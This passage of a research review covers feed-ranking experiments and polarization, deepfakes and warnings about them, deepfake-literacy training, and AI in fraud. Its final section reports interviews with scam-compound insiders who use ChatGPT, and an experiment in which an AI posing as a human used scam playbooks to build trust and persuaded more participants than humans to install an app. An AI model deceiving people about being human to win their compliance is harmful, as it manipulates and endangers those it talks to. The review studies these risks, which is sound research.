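Milli and colleagues separated the effect of Twitter's algorithm from that of users' choices about whom to follow. In February 2023, they collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten latest posts from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order. The posts the algorithm chose expressed 0.24 standard deviations more hostility toward the other party and left readers feeling 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents. Among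 political posts, those the algorithm chose were also 0.75 standard deviations angrier.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 American users. Users valued the political posts that the algorithm chose 0.18 standard deviations less than those in the chronological feed. Epstein and colleagues trace the mismatch between the feed and users' values to what people engage with.

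One possible remedy is to rank posts by what users say they want. When Milli and colleagues simulated this with the posts they had collected, anger and hostility fell. However, the posts that disappeared were mostly those by the reader's political opponents and those attacking the reader's own side, while attacks on opponents stayed about as common. Such a feed could therefore give users an even more one-sided view. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile posts largely avoided this problem.

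These figures describe how people felt about their opponents just after reading a single post. They are also scaled by the variation between ratings of posts, so the 0.17 isn't comparable with a change in someone's general feelings about a party. To measure that kind of change, researchers have to alter people's feeds and wait.

### Switching the algorithm off, and on

Academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran several experiments on feed ranking during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Surveys conducted for up to three months found no detectable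 change in their affective polarization.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users that kept the ranking but reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third. Polarization again did not detectably change. Reducing the number of reshared posts did not change political attitudes either, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, the Niskanen Center's interview with Guess.

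These results count against the simple explanation that ranked feeds divide people by showing them mostly content from their own side. But the participants in all these experiments had already used a ranked feed, and its effects may continue after it is switched off. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, which made it possible to test this. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed, so the experiment could test the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

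Switching it on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching it off did not move them back. The likely reason is that the algorithm influences whom people follow. It showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and people who switched to it started following more conservative activists. If they went back to a chronological feed, they would still see those activists' posts. A chronological feed can therefore still carry the influence of an algorithm that its user has left behind, and this may be why switching the algorithm off at Meta did so little. (People who choose a chronological feed may also simply react differently, which Gauthier and colleagues could not rule out.)

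Even with this explanation, the results don't support the hypothesis that X's ranking makes people more hostile to their political opponents. Switching the algorithm on had an effect of −0.004 standard deviations on an index that combines affective polarization with partisanship, and switching it off had an effect of 0.002. If the ranking increased hostility within seven weeks, switching it on should have clearly raised the index.

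### Moving only the hostile posts

Switching a feed from ranked to chronological order changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) tested a change to only one kind of content, hostile political posts. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their X feed before it appeared. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four counted as hostile.

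The extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants, while for others it added hostile posts that matched their own politics. Each group had its own comparison group with an unaltered feed. The experiment took place in the summer of 2024, a few months before the presidential election, and 1,256 people completed it. It lasted ten days, with altered feeds for the last seven.

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 points warmer towards the opposing party's supporters on the 100-point feeling thermometer, while those who saw more ended up 2.48 points colder. Both estimates are quite uncertain, and the plausible range for the first is 0.15 to 4.06 points. The changes also affected how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but not the emotions they reported after the experiment.

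Nearly three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. The experiment is an exception to the idea that steering has little effect on how people see others if they don't notice it. The extension changed which examples of their opponents participants came across, so it could affect their views even if they never discovered any manipulation to resent. The Cynical Email Helper in Critch and Russell's story works in much the same way.

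It's less clear how much each hostile post matters. The first change cut exposure to such posts by 91% and the second raised it by only 23%, yet their effects were about the same size. Perhaps a few conspicuous posts cause most of the harm, so that adding some matters more than removing many, but the estimates are too rough to tell.

### Feeds designed to reduce hostility

Piccardi and colleagues' experiment shows that a feed can shift people's feelings in either direction. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether better rankings could improve relations between groups over a longer period in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They held a design competition, chose three entries and added two designs of their own. A browser extension applied these rankings to Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, which included the US election. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729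 kept their normal feeds.

| What the ranking did | Affective polarization (s.d.) | Generalized trust (s.d.) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved up compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts | −0.015 | +0.025 |
| Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | +0.097* |
| Replaced political posts with ones that challenge party stereotypes | −0.020 | +0.041 |
| Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | +0.078 |
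| Added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044* | +0.068 |
| All five together | −0.027* | +0.062* |

*\* Distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.*

The last column measures trust in people in general, which hardly any experiment on AI persuasion or steering has done. The increase for all five rankings together is small, equivalent to 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, but it is direct evidence on link 3 of the chain, the step from steering to trust.

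The trust result is also fairly fragile. Trust was a secondary outcome and one of eight survey outcomes reported. If the altered feeds had no effect, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one of eight independent outcomes would pass a 5% test by luck. The study found no detectable change in empathy with the other party, support for political violence, well-being or knowledge of the news. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although people with altered and normal feeds dropped out at about the same rate.

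Polarization fell because people seemed to warm towards the other party and cool towards their own, though neither change was clear on its own. By itself, a gap that narrowed this way would be a mixed result for cohesion, but trust also rose, which suggests that people had not simply become more negative about everyone.

The comparison is also with the platforms' normal feeds, not with life without social media. It therefore shows that a different ranking could make people slightly more trusting, but not that the current ranking has made them less trusting than they would otherwise be.

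The rankings had little effect on how long people used the platforms. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. The ranking that moved outrage down did not have this drawback, which makes it the most promising of the five.

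The same approach can work on a smaller scale, in the comments below a news article. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (2024) found that ranking constructive and curious comments higher increased perceived respect and trustworthiness. These impressions of a discussion may not carry over to people outside it.

### Why the results differ

The effects are easier to compare in standard deviations. Among Stray and colleagues' participants, the gap in warmth between the two parties had a standard deviation of 35.07 points, so the 1.48-point reduction in the gap equals 0.042 standard deviations. Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the opposing party, so dividing their results by the same figure assumes that participants' feelings about their own party stayed the same.

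| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on affective polarization (s.d.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological order, Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Up to 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer like-minded sources, Facebook, 2020 | About 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on, X, 2023 | 7 weeks | −0.004 (with partisanship) |
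| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched off, X, 2023 | 7 weeks | +0.002 (with partisanship) |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts, X, 2024 | 1 week | −0.060 |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts, X, 2024 | 1 week | +0.071 |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings, three platforms, 2024–25 | About 6 months | −0.042 (warmth gap alone); −0.027 (full index) |

Even the largest of these effects is small. A fall of 1.48 points would take the average gap in Stray and colleagues' study from about 40 points to 39. Stray and colleagues also compare it with the long-term rise in American polarization. It equals about two and a half years of that rise, which sounds more impressive because the rise is only about 0.6 points a year. The chatbot conversations in Kim and colleagues' experiment reduced polarization by more than this, but the effect didn't last. A new ranking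 could matter more even if its effect at any one time were smaller, because a platform can keep it running for every user.

The results probably differ because the experiments changed different things. Those that found an effect selected posts by their content, while those that found none changed the order of posts or their sources. Most of the posts someone sees can come from like-minded friends and have little to do with politics. A chronological feed could also remove some hostile posts while adding other political ones, as it seems to have done on Facebook.

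Differences in exposure may also help explain why one week in Piccardi and colleagues' study had at least as large an effect as several months in Stray and colleagues'. Piccardi and colleagues recruited people whose feeds were at least 5% political and told them to use X every day. They had it open for an average of 44 minutes a day. Stray and colleagues' participants averaged about eight and a half minutes a day across the three platforms, because the extension worked only on computers, not phones.

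The political timing of the experiments explains less of the difference in their results. Piccardi and colleagues and Stray and colleagues ran theirs around a heated election and found effects, while Gauthier and colleagues ran theirs in a quieter summer and found none. But the Meta experiments also took place around an election.

The evidence on differences between platforms is also unclear. X is more political than most, and among Stray and colleagues' participants who had not been using X beforehand, polarization fell by only 0.015 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. But when the researchers excluded only people who used X for more than five minutes a week, it fell by 0.027, the same as in the whole sample.

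Some of the disagreement may not be real. Gauthier and colleagues' p-values imply a margin of error of roughly 0.03 standard deviations either way. Their experiment makes a large effect within seven weeks unlikely, but it could have missed one as small as the effect on Stray and colleagues' full index.

### What changing one person's feed leaves out

Each of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people on a platform with many millions of users. Everyone else kept seeing the usual posts, and people who post kept writing for the usual ranking. The results therefore show the effect of changing one person's feed while the rest of the platform stays the same. Lerman's hypothesis is about the whole loop, but these experiments test only how the posts people see affect how they feel.

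An experiment on scattered individuals can underestimate the effect of changing every feed. Suppose a new ranking directly makes each user 1.5 points less hostile. Suppose also that less hostile users write friendlier posts, which soften each user by a further 0.3 points for every point that everyone else softens. If the platform changes every feed, the total effect *T* is 1.5 + 0.3*T*, or about 2.1 points. If the further softening is 0.6 instead of 0.3, the total is 3.75. The experiment would find 1.5 in both cases, because the people around its participants haven't changed.

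Trust may depend on these missing effects even more than warmth does. How far people trust strangers probably depends on how strangers treat them, and a participant with a gentler feed still gets replies from strangers whose feeds show as much angry content as before.

The incentives of people who post could matter even more. A politician who gains followers by insulting opponents has no reason to stop because a few thousand people no longer see the insults, but might well change tone if nobody saw them. Stray and colleagues expect such responses to make the benefits larger than those they measured, and they cite research in which less polarized users shared less polarizing posts. This is plausible but not certain, because people might also learn to phrase contempt so that a language model scores it as compassion, or take their audience to a platform that still rewards outrage.

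The experiments could also miss harm that ranking has done to a platform as a whole. Years of engagement ranking may have led politicians, journalists and ordinary users to write more aggressively, in which case even a chronological feed now contains posts written to rank well. Switching off the algorithm for one person would then have little effect, even if ranking had done a lot of harm.

Whole platforms can also develop in ways that nobody could predict from individual users. Lerman describes the MusicLab experiment, in which people chose among songs by unknown artists and the site ranked the songs by earlier downloads. A few songs came to dominate, but which ones varied widely between identical copies of the site, and a song's quality poorly predicted its success. Researchers could see this only because they compared entire copies of the site. An equivalent experiment on social media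 would change the feeds of whole communities at once.

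## Experiments on AI fakes and warnings about them

Experiments on AI fakes come closest to testing the indirect effect, a loss of trust among people who haven't been deceived. Some experiments show people a fake, while others only tell them that fakes exist or let them find out how hard fakes are to recognise. If a warning alone makes people doubt genuine sources, their loss of trust can't be the result of being deceived by a fake.

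### What a fake does to its viewers

Vaccari and Chadwick ran one of the earliest of these experiments in 2020, with 2,005 British adults. They used a well-known video in which a synthetic Barack Obama insults Donald Trump, before the comedian Jordan Peele appears and reveals that he is doing the voice. Some participants saw the whole video, and others saw a short clip that ended before the reveal. Similar shares of every group (15 to 17%) believed Obama had really said it, but about 36% of those who saw a clip were unsure, compared with 28% of those who saw the whole video.

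Vaccari and Chadwick conclude that this uncertainty lowers trust in news on social media. The evidence for that step is much weaker. Unsure participants reported less trust, but the experiment didn't assign uncertainty at random, and people who answer "I don't know" may differ from others in many ways. When the randomly assigned groups are compared, the estimates imply that trust was only about 0.01 points lower on a four-point scale among people who saw a clip, a difference far too small to distinguish from zero.

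Other fakes have fooled more people. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes an experiment in which deepfakes convinced over 40% of a representative sample of Americans that made-up scandals had happened. Fake text headlines and audio recordings were just as convincing. By contrast, *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake scandal videos harmed reputations but text-only fakes did not. Journalists' fact checks reduced the harm. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are* reports that a deepfake can harm the reputation of the person shown even among viewers who recognise it as fake, but that the harm mostly fades within a week and doesn't spread to viewers' wider political beliefs.

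Fakes may also teach people to distrust anything that looks odd. For Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, 365 Americans watched a seven-minute lesson about viruses, in which the presenter's face, voice or both were either real or synthetic. The flaws that the AI left behind made the lesson less credible, although people learned about as much from it. In two further experiments, the researchers blurred a genuine recording with a ghostly double image, and it lost credibility too. A witness with a poor camera could therefore pay a price for looking like a fake. (The data are from 2023. As generators improve, viewers will lose even this unreliable clue.)

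In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photo or a matching AI image. Many people thought the real photo was AI-generated. Demand for the outlet's newsletter and its perceived quality were both about 10 percentage points lower among people who believed the picture was AI-generated, even when it was genuine. The researchers randomly assigned the pictures but not these beliefs, so part of the gap may reflect other differences between readers who suspect AI and those who don't.

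### Warnings that make real videos look fake

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested warnings about deepfakes in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*. In their first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched a video of an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. Half of each group also read a warning above the video that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said.

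The warning made viewers more suspicious of both the deepfake and the real video, when ideally it would have done so only for the deepfake. On a seven-point scale, warned viewers agreed more strongly that the video was fake, by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real video. Like Ben in the example of the 100 phone calls, they were no better at telling the two apart.

The second experiment used only a genuine clip from 2002, in which the Republican Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All 1,925 participants knew his party, so the promise was surprising. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24% to 35%. Warned viewers were also 14 percentage points less likely to say that Romney had ever supported access to abortion. What the warning said about the technology was true, but it left some viewers misinformed about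 Romney, even though they had watched him make the promise.

This is strong evidence that a warning can backfire, but the warning's placement made that more likely. A viewer might reasonably take a warning directly above a video as a hint that the video is fake. Someone who reads about deepfakes a few days before seeing a clip of a senator may not connect the two. Ternovski and colleagues point out that they didn't test how quickly the effect fades, and that people usually hear about deepfakes from the news, perhaps many times.

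### A quiz for newspaper readers

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2025) reports a much larger experiment on awareness of AI fakes. Campante, Durante and colleagues ran it with Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German daily, through the newspaper's website and mailing list in February and March 2025. Of the 17,199 participants, 94% were subscribers.

Half of the participants saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which were AI-generated. The others saw similar pairs of real pictures and had to say which countries they were taken in. Both quizzes took about four minutes, but only the first group learned how hard AI images are to recognise. That group got 28% of its answers right, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four possible answers, while the other group got 88% right.

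Concern about misinformation rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and average trust in six news outlets and platforms fell by about 0.1. Trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung fell too. These are small movements in absolute terms. On a scale from 0 to 3, average trust across the six fell by 0.04 points, and trust in the newspaper by 0.02 from a starting level of 2.91. (In July 2026, Campante and colleagues described the fall as 0.05 standard deviations. That is roughly the figure for each outlet taken singly, while the 0.1 is for an average of all six, which varies less from person to person.)

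The researchers were also able to track how about 6,000 of the participants used the newspaper's site. People who had taken the AI quiz trusted the paper slightly less but used it more.

| Outcome | Effect of the AI quiz |
|---|---|
| Daily visits, first 3 days | +2.5% |
| Daily visits, days 1–5 | +0.085 on a base of 4.65 |
| Daily visits, days 6–10 | +0.063, could be chance |
| Daily visits, days 16–20 | +0.033, could be chance |
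| Still subscribed after 5 months | +1.1 percentage points |

The effect on subscriptions is the more impressive result. About 4% of the comparison group had cancelled after five months, and the quiz cut that rate by roughly a third. A four-minute quiz rarely changes anything five months later, and the estimate is not very precise. But the gap between the groups grew month by month, and it also appeared when the researchers compared quiz-takers with similar subscribers who had taken no quiz.

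The effects on attitudes seem not to have lasted as long as the effect on subscriptions. A follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different sample of 1,683 people, detected no effect on concern or on trust in any outlet. But almost everyone surveyed gave the newspaper the highest possible trust score, so the survey would have been unlikely to detect a loss of trust in it among a few sceptics.

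### Trusting a source less and using it more

Campante and colleagues suggest that demand for a source depends on how much people trust it compared with the alternatives. If so, the combination is not contradictory.

Suppose a reader believes that 95% of the pictures in her newspaper and 80% of those in her social media feed are genuine. After failing the quiz, she lowers these estimates to 92% and 60%. She now trusts both sources less, but the gap between them has grown from 15 percentage points to 32, so she has more reason than before to open the newspaper to find out what happened at a demonstration.

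In the researchers' model, readers want accurate reports, and AI adds an error, Δ, to reports from ordinary sources. A trustworthy outlet can check its material, so its added error is only *α*Δ, with *α* between 0 and 1. Trust in the outlet still falls because *α*Δ is above zero. Demand for the outlet rises if *α* is small enough, but falls if *α* is close to 1, because the outlet is then barely better protected than an ordinary source. The rise in demand therefore depends on newspapers being able to catch fakes, which the quiz didn't test.

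The survey answers support this explanation only weakly. Trust in Instagram and in the tabloid *Bild* fell by 0.05 points each, while trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung fell by 0.02, so Süddeutsche Zeitung's lead over both grew. But trust in TikTok, which was already close to zero and had little room to fall, also fell by only 0.02 points. The quiz also didn't detectably change how much readers said they were willing to pay.

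A bigger limitation is that nearly all the participants already paid for the newspaper and trusted it almost completely, so other people may not react like this. Visits didn't rise among people who had rarely visited the site. Rasul (2025), in *It's All Fake News*, describes a less welcome response, in which people who grow sceptical of news outlets turn to alternative channels. Someone who thinks the established press lies could take the same quiz and conclude that only a video blogger they follow is honest. One of the researchers also works for the newspaper, and the result suits the industry. Price (2025), in *AI increases misinformation and the value of trusted news*, presented it to publishers as showing the "risks and rewards of credibility".

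Still, the experiment is good evidence that awareness of AI fakes doesn't necessarily make people give up on all sources. They may fall back on sources they already know, much as employers on Freelancer.com fell back on reputation scores. An honest new source, such as a local news site, would then probably find it harder to attract an audience.

### Calling real evidence fake

The liar's dividend is a different kind of indirect effect, because a liar tries to exploit people's doubts about real evidence. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested this effect in five survey experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read an invented response in which the politician called the story misinformation.

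The response either suggested that nobody can know what is true any more, or blamed political enemies and appealed to loyal supporters. EGAP's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* explains that the researchers also compared these claims with a plain denial, an apology and silence.

Both forms of the claim worked when the evidence was a written report. They raised support for the politician, including among people outside the politician's party, and worked better than apologising or staying silent. A fact check could wipe out the gain. The claims largely failed when the evidence was a video.

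That last result fits poorly with the theory, since deepfakes should help a liar most when the evidence is a video. It is consistent with the calculation by Darapaneni and colleagues that a viewer would usually be right to believe a recording, even with many fakes circulating. But the result may not last, because people's sense of what AI can fabricate has had time to change since Schiff and colleagues published in February 2024. In the experiments, false claims of misinformation also did not reduce general trust in the media. A politician who falsely calls a report fake may therefore escape some blame without making the public more cynical, at least after a single attempt.

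Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied reactions outside the laboratory, in Sudan, where the army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, have been at war since April 2023. Mohamed sorted the most-liked comments under two posts on X. One post shared an AI-made recording in which the army's commander seemed to order an attack on civilians. In the other, a politician named Mubarak Ardol falsely claimed that an embarrassing leaked recording of him was AI-made.

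Commenters mostly judged both cases correctly. Of 106 comments on the fake recording, 82% rejected the post and 9% accepted it. Of 105 comments on Ardol's denial, 91% rejected it and 2% believed him. But commenters seldom did so by examining the recordings. Only about a tenth of the reasons for rejecting the fake concerned AI. Far more concerned the man who posted it, and some commenters thought the recording was real and defended what the commander seemed to say. More people discussed the technology in Ardol's case, arguing that AI couldn't yet produce several overlapping voices and inside jokes. That argument was reasonable in 2023 but gets weaker every year.

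In the third case, people wanted the evidence to be fake. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread a false rumour that Hemedti, the leader of the Rapid Support Forces, was dead, and claimed that any video of him was AI-generated or showed a double. Mohamed cites a survey by the fact-checking organisation Beam Reports in which 47% of the 378 people who had seen a video of him after the rumour began either didn't believe the video or weren't sure.

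The cases suggest that the claim "it's AI" persuades people who already want to reject the evidence and does little for an unpopular politician. Chesney and Citron predicted much the same. The evidence is limited, because people who comment on X are not typical of Sudan's population, a handful of posts can't represent a war, and Mohamed had to infer beliefs from short remarks. There was also no comparison group, so we can't tell how many people would have doubted the videos of Hemedti if nobody had heard of deepfakes. Some might have, since rumours that a leader is dead and a double has taken his place are much older than AI.

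### Does training make people doubt what is real?

Warnings alone may make people more suspicious without helping them spot fakes. Researchers disagree about whether teaching people what to look for avoids this problem.

On the optimistic side, a researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reports that written information and interactive games both helped people spot political deepfakes. However, a higher detection rate can't settle the dispute, because someone who calls every video fake will detect all the fakes. Studies also need to measure whether people still recognise genuine material as genuine.

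Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, measured both. They gave Americans one of five short lessons, or none, and then showed them ten AI images and five real ones. Three of the lessons taught people to spot common errors in AI images, such as merged fingers or impossible shadows. One used written tips, one used tips with example pictures, and one was a game. The main study analysed responses from 1,112 people, and a repeat analysed responses from 561.

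| Lesson | Fakes recognised, main study | Real images accepted, main study | Fakes recognised, repeat | Real images accepted, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 84% | 68% | 83% |
| Written tips | 69% | 83% | 80% | 78% |
| Tips with pictures | 74% | 80% | 81% | 83% |
| Game | 66% | 81% | 78% | 75% |
| Practice with feedback | 60% | 84% | 69% | 85% |
| How AI makes images | 64% | 84% | 72% | 80% |

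The tips with pictures clearly helped people recognise fakes. Two weeks later, the benefit was no longer detectable in the main study, though some of it remained in the repeat study.

The data don't quite support Geissler and colleagues' conclusion that their lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images. They had planned to count a difference of under five percentage points as harmless, but the tests for this were inconclusive, so a larger loss remained possible. For the tips with pictures, the main study's results were compatible with anything from a small gain to a loss of about nine points. In the repeat, people who played the game accepted clearly fewer real images. In all six comparisons, people taught to look for errors accepted fewer real images than people without a lesson, though most of these differences could be due to chance.

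Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many fakes people meet. Two thirds of the images in the experiment were fake. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 were. Taken at face value, the main study's figures for the tips with pictures imply that the lesson would help someone catch six or seven more fakes but wrongly reject about 38 more real images. It would prevent more mistakes than it caused only if over 23% of images were fake. With the figures from the repeat, where the tips barely increased wrong rejections of real images, the threshold would be under 2%. The dispute therefore depends on a difference of a few percentage points in how often people wrongly reject real images, which neither study was large enough to measure precisely.

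Other studies have found the side effect more clearly. *Echoes of Doubt* (2025) reports that information about generative AI made news less believable. Geissler and colleagues describe two earlier studies, by Guo and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, in which training also made people worse at recognising genuine images. Chen and colleagues suspected that the cause was a lack of real pictures in the training. People who see only fakes may learn to distrust pictures in general. The feedback exercise in the table is consistent with this, because it mixed five real images with five fakes and did not lower acceptance of real ones, although it didn't improve detection either.

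Training people to spot fakes doesn't necessarily make them doubt real content, but a programme that reports only how many fakes its graduates catch can't show whether it did. The training may also go out of date quickly. Tips about fingers and shadows work only while image generators get those details wrong, and someone who has learned them could end up trusting a flawless fake more than a real photo with strange lighting.

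### Trust in news and trust in people

Nearly all these experiments measure trust in a recording, a news outlet or a named politician. None reports whether participants afterwards thought less of people in general, which is what link 3 of the chain requires.

Findings about trust in the media may not carry over to trust in other people. A reader who no longer believes pictures online might decide that many people are dishonest and become warier of strangers too. Or she might blame a few criminals and some software, and ask her neighbours for news instead of checking her phone. The readers who visited Süddeutsche Zeitung more after the quiz show that distrust of one source can strengthen reliance on another, and the same could be true of people.

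The comments from Sudan offer a hint that a dispute over a fake can turn into hostility towards a group. Many of those who rejected the fake recording attacked the Israeli news presenter who had shared it, and one accused him and his "fellow Jewish media friends" of supporting the other side's crimes. But the commenters were already living through a civil war, and the hostility may well have come first.

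The German experiment could have tested for a change in generalized trust by adding one question to the end of its quiz, on whether most people can be trusted. An experiment of that size can usually detect a change of about 0.04 standard deviations, which is smaller than the rise in generalized trust that Stray and colleagues found when they re-ranked people's feeds.

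## Complaint records, victim surveys and trials of AI in scams

If AI deception makes people trust each other less, fraud is one of the most likely places to see it, because fraud victims, unlike people who fail a quiz about AI images, lose money and usually find out why. The effect on a whole society depends partly on how many people AI-assisted fraud reaches, and estimates of that number differ widely.

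### What victims report

In 2025, the FBI received 1,008,597 complaints about internet crime, with losses of $20.9 billion. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), 22,364 of these complaints (about 2%) mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million (about 4% of the total). The bureau had not counted such complaints before, so the figures can't show a trend.

Investment fraud made up 71% of the losses in complaints that mentioned AI. It was also the type of fraud in which AI came up most often.

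| Type of fraud | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Fake jobs | $363 million | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Romance and false emergencies | $929 million | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Fake payment requests to businesses | $3,047 million | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
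| Fake government officials | $798 million | $7.1 million | 0.9% |

The AI scam people may fear most is a call in the voice of a relative in trouble, like the call about the daughter's bail. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to such "distress" scams, under 1% of all reported AI-related losses.

Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) reports a survey of 5,173 American adults, which also reached victims who had never complained to anyone. Banks, phone companies and Meta helped pay for it. Six percent said that a scammer had tricked them out of money in 2025, which implies about 15 million victims nationwide. Their average loss was $4,371, so Gallup puts the total at about $68 billion, with a plausible range of $33 billion to $114 billion. The range is wide because a few very large losses strongly affect the average.

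Victims or members of their households said that 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake. That is fewer than 60 of the 472 people who described a scam, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 9% to 15%.

### Why the figures disagree

Gallup found that victims reported only 13% of scams to the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer complaints, or to federal law enforcement. The share was 20% for losses of at least $2,000 but 3% for losses under $125, so complaint records overrepresent large losses. *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today* (Gottfried, Park and Anderson, 2025), a Pew Research Center survey of 9,397 American adults, found that 26% of people who had lost money online told a law enforcement agency.

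The two sources also count AI differently. Gallup asked everyone who described a scam whether it involved AI, while the FBI counts only complaints that refer to it. The FBI's total also includes crimes such as data breaches and threats of violence, which Gallup left out. Because of these differences, the 12% and 2% figures don't necessarily contradict each other.

Complaint records and victim surveys can't detect AI that the victim didn't notice. Someone who gets a friendly message in good English can't tell whether software translated it. If half of all scams used AI and one in 25 victims of those scams noticed and mentioned it, the FBI would record AI in 2% of complaints. It would record the same 2% if a tenth of scams used AI and one in five of their victims mentioned it. The recorded share is therefore a poor guide to the true share, and the FBI thinks many victims don't realise how far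 AI may be involved.

Some errors overcount scams that use AI. If a criminal sells shares in an imaginary AI company without using any AI, the victim's complaint could still mention AI. Victims can also blame AI for a call that a person made.

Even a correct report that a scam used AI doesn't show that AI caused the loss. If criminals use AI in 100 successful scams, and 70 would have succeeded anyway, AI has added only 30. Complaint records and victim surveys count all 100, but the 30 matter more for judging whether AI makes society less trusting.

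The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, and $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so the AI estimate appears to be the FBI's $893 million multiplied by the same factor as the total. That would account for victims who never complain, but not for those who complain without knowing that the scammer used AI.

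### Inside the scam compounds

Scammers know better than their victims whether a scam used AI. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders of romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of human trafficking whom gangs had forced to work. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

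The scams have three stages. Workers first contact large numbers of people and drop those who seem poor or sceptical. They then spend weeks or months building a friendship or romance with the rest. Finally, senior staff persuade the victim to put money into a fake investment. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages, which consist largely of scripted text conversations. Other gangs may divide the work differently.

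From late 2024, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said their operations used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. But only 6% of the investment fraud complaints to the FBI mentioned AI.

The official figure for losses to scams involving AI could be billions of dollars too low. The FBI recorded $7.2 billion in losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and attributes most of this fraud to organised groups in Southeast Asia that use forced labour. If those groups use AI as routinely as the 34 insiders described, it may have played some part in losses up to eight times the official $893 million, or about a third of all losses reported to the FBI. This estimate is at the high end because the insiders were not a random sample of the industry, and in some cases AI may only have translated a greeting.

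The interviews also give reasons not to blame AI for the whole sum. The gangs grew large using human workers, and insiders said that trafficked labour still cost less than AI. Nobody described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. In every account, senior people took over for the final stage, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

### A week with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether AI could build trust as well as people can. They told participants the study was about how relationships form online. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 completed it. For a week, each participant spent at least 15 minutes a day texting each of two partners. One partner was a person with six hours of training, and the other was an AI posing as a person. Both followed plans based on scammers' playbooks but kept the friendship platonic. On the seventh day, each partner asked the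 participant to install a harmless app.

The AI persuaded 46% of participants to install its app, compared with 18% for the human partners. Participants also reported more emotional trust in the AI, and one said after learning it was an AI, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." A few briefly suspected during the study that it was a machine, but nearly all of them decided it was human.

The difference in compliance is about six people. Each participant dealt with both partners, so judging whether the difference could be due to chance requires knowing how many people complied with only one of them, which the two percentages don't show. The partners also made different requests. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle app, and some people may have had more use for the productivity app.

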